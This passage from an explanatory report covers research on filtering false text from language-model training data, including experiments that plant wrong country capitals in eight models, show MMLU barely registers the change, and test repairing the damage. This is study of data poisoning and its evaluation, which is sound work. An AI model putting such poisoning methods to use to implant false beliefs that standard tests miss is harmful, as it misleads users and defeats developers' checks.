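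The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts, and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Leaving out the false posts prevented nearly all of the false claims. However, posts about this single story made up a high share of the training text, 1.76 percent, and the researchers knew exactly which passages were false.

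Models trained without the false posts still did not learn the truth. When Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, none of the final models gave the correct answer, 24. They also checked whether each reported number fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. The models trained on false posts failed 86 of 96 checks, compared with 68 for neutral text and 48 for corrected posts. Replacing the false posts with corrected ones worked better than removing them, as in the experiments on harmful text.

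They also rewrote the passages to test the number and the wording separately. When passages gave the correct number but the wrong legal claim, that police had arrested 24 people for arson, 58 percent of answers contained false statements about arrests. When passages gave the correct legal claim but the wrong number, that police had charged 183 people, no answers did, though the models often repeated the wrong number. A filter that checked only figures would miss the passages with the false arrest claim.

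### Measuring and repairing the damage

A reliability filter is hard to evaluate because standard tests can miss falsehoods that a model has learned. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of each of eight existing models on statements naming the wrong capitals for certain countries (1,000 per country) and a matched copy on statements naming the right ones. When asked directly, the models trained on wrong capitals preferred them at least 95.8 percent of the time. But the only one of these models tested on MMLU scored just 0.31 points below its matched copy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

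The false statements had a smaller and less predictable effect when the models had to use the facts rather than answer direct questions about them. In a guessing game, each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The misled models' answers led to the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their matched copies' answers did. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because many of the new errors pointed to cities that the false statements had never named. A developer who tested a filter only with direct questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate its benefit.

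Filtering would matter less if developers could easily correct a model's false beliefs later. Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct misled models by training them on the true capitals. The models then preferred the right answer at least 96.4 percent of the time, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4 percent.

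This result supports keeping false text out from the start, but it comes from three runs of a single model, with training data in which false statements had completely replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, the corrected models still scored 82.7 percent. The damage from ordinary misinformation may therefore be much easier to repair.

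### Whether a model needs to read falsehoods

If this kind of filter removes every instance of a false claim, the model may not recognise the claim when a user repeats it. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it. A claim-matching filter could make the problem worse by removing fact-checks along with hoaxes, since both contain the claim.

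Nobody seems to have tested the objection directly for factual claims. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire prompts did not include the false story, so they show whether a model produces it on its own, not whether it would reject it. A better test would be to have a user present the story as true to models trained with and without the false posts, and compare how the models judge it.

The PleIAs models offer some indirect evidence against the objection. Their training text came from a small set of chosen articles instead of a web crawl, yet they matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model, on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception. But their corpus also included written-out reasoning, and removing it lowered the 600-million-parameter model's score on that test by 9.1 points. The models' performance may therefore be due more to the reasoning than to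 reduced exposure to false text.

The PleIAs researchers also trained their models to refuse, correct the question or express uncertainty, which was the right response in about 20 percent of the question-and-answer examples drawn from the articles. They reasoned that a model trained only on questions with confident answers would learn always to answer. Their largest model declined to answer on about 67 percent of the subjects outside the chosen articles, compared with 7 percent for OLMoE.

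If those examples caused the caution, a model can learn to treat a claim with caution from text that marks it as doubtful, without training on pages that assert it. A developer could then remove a hoax but keep the article that debunks it. The classifier would have to tell the two apart, and HarmFormer often confuses reporting with promotion, which suggests that current classifiers would often fail to do so.
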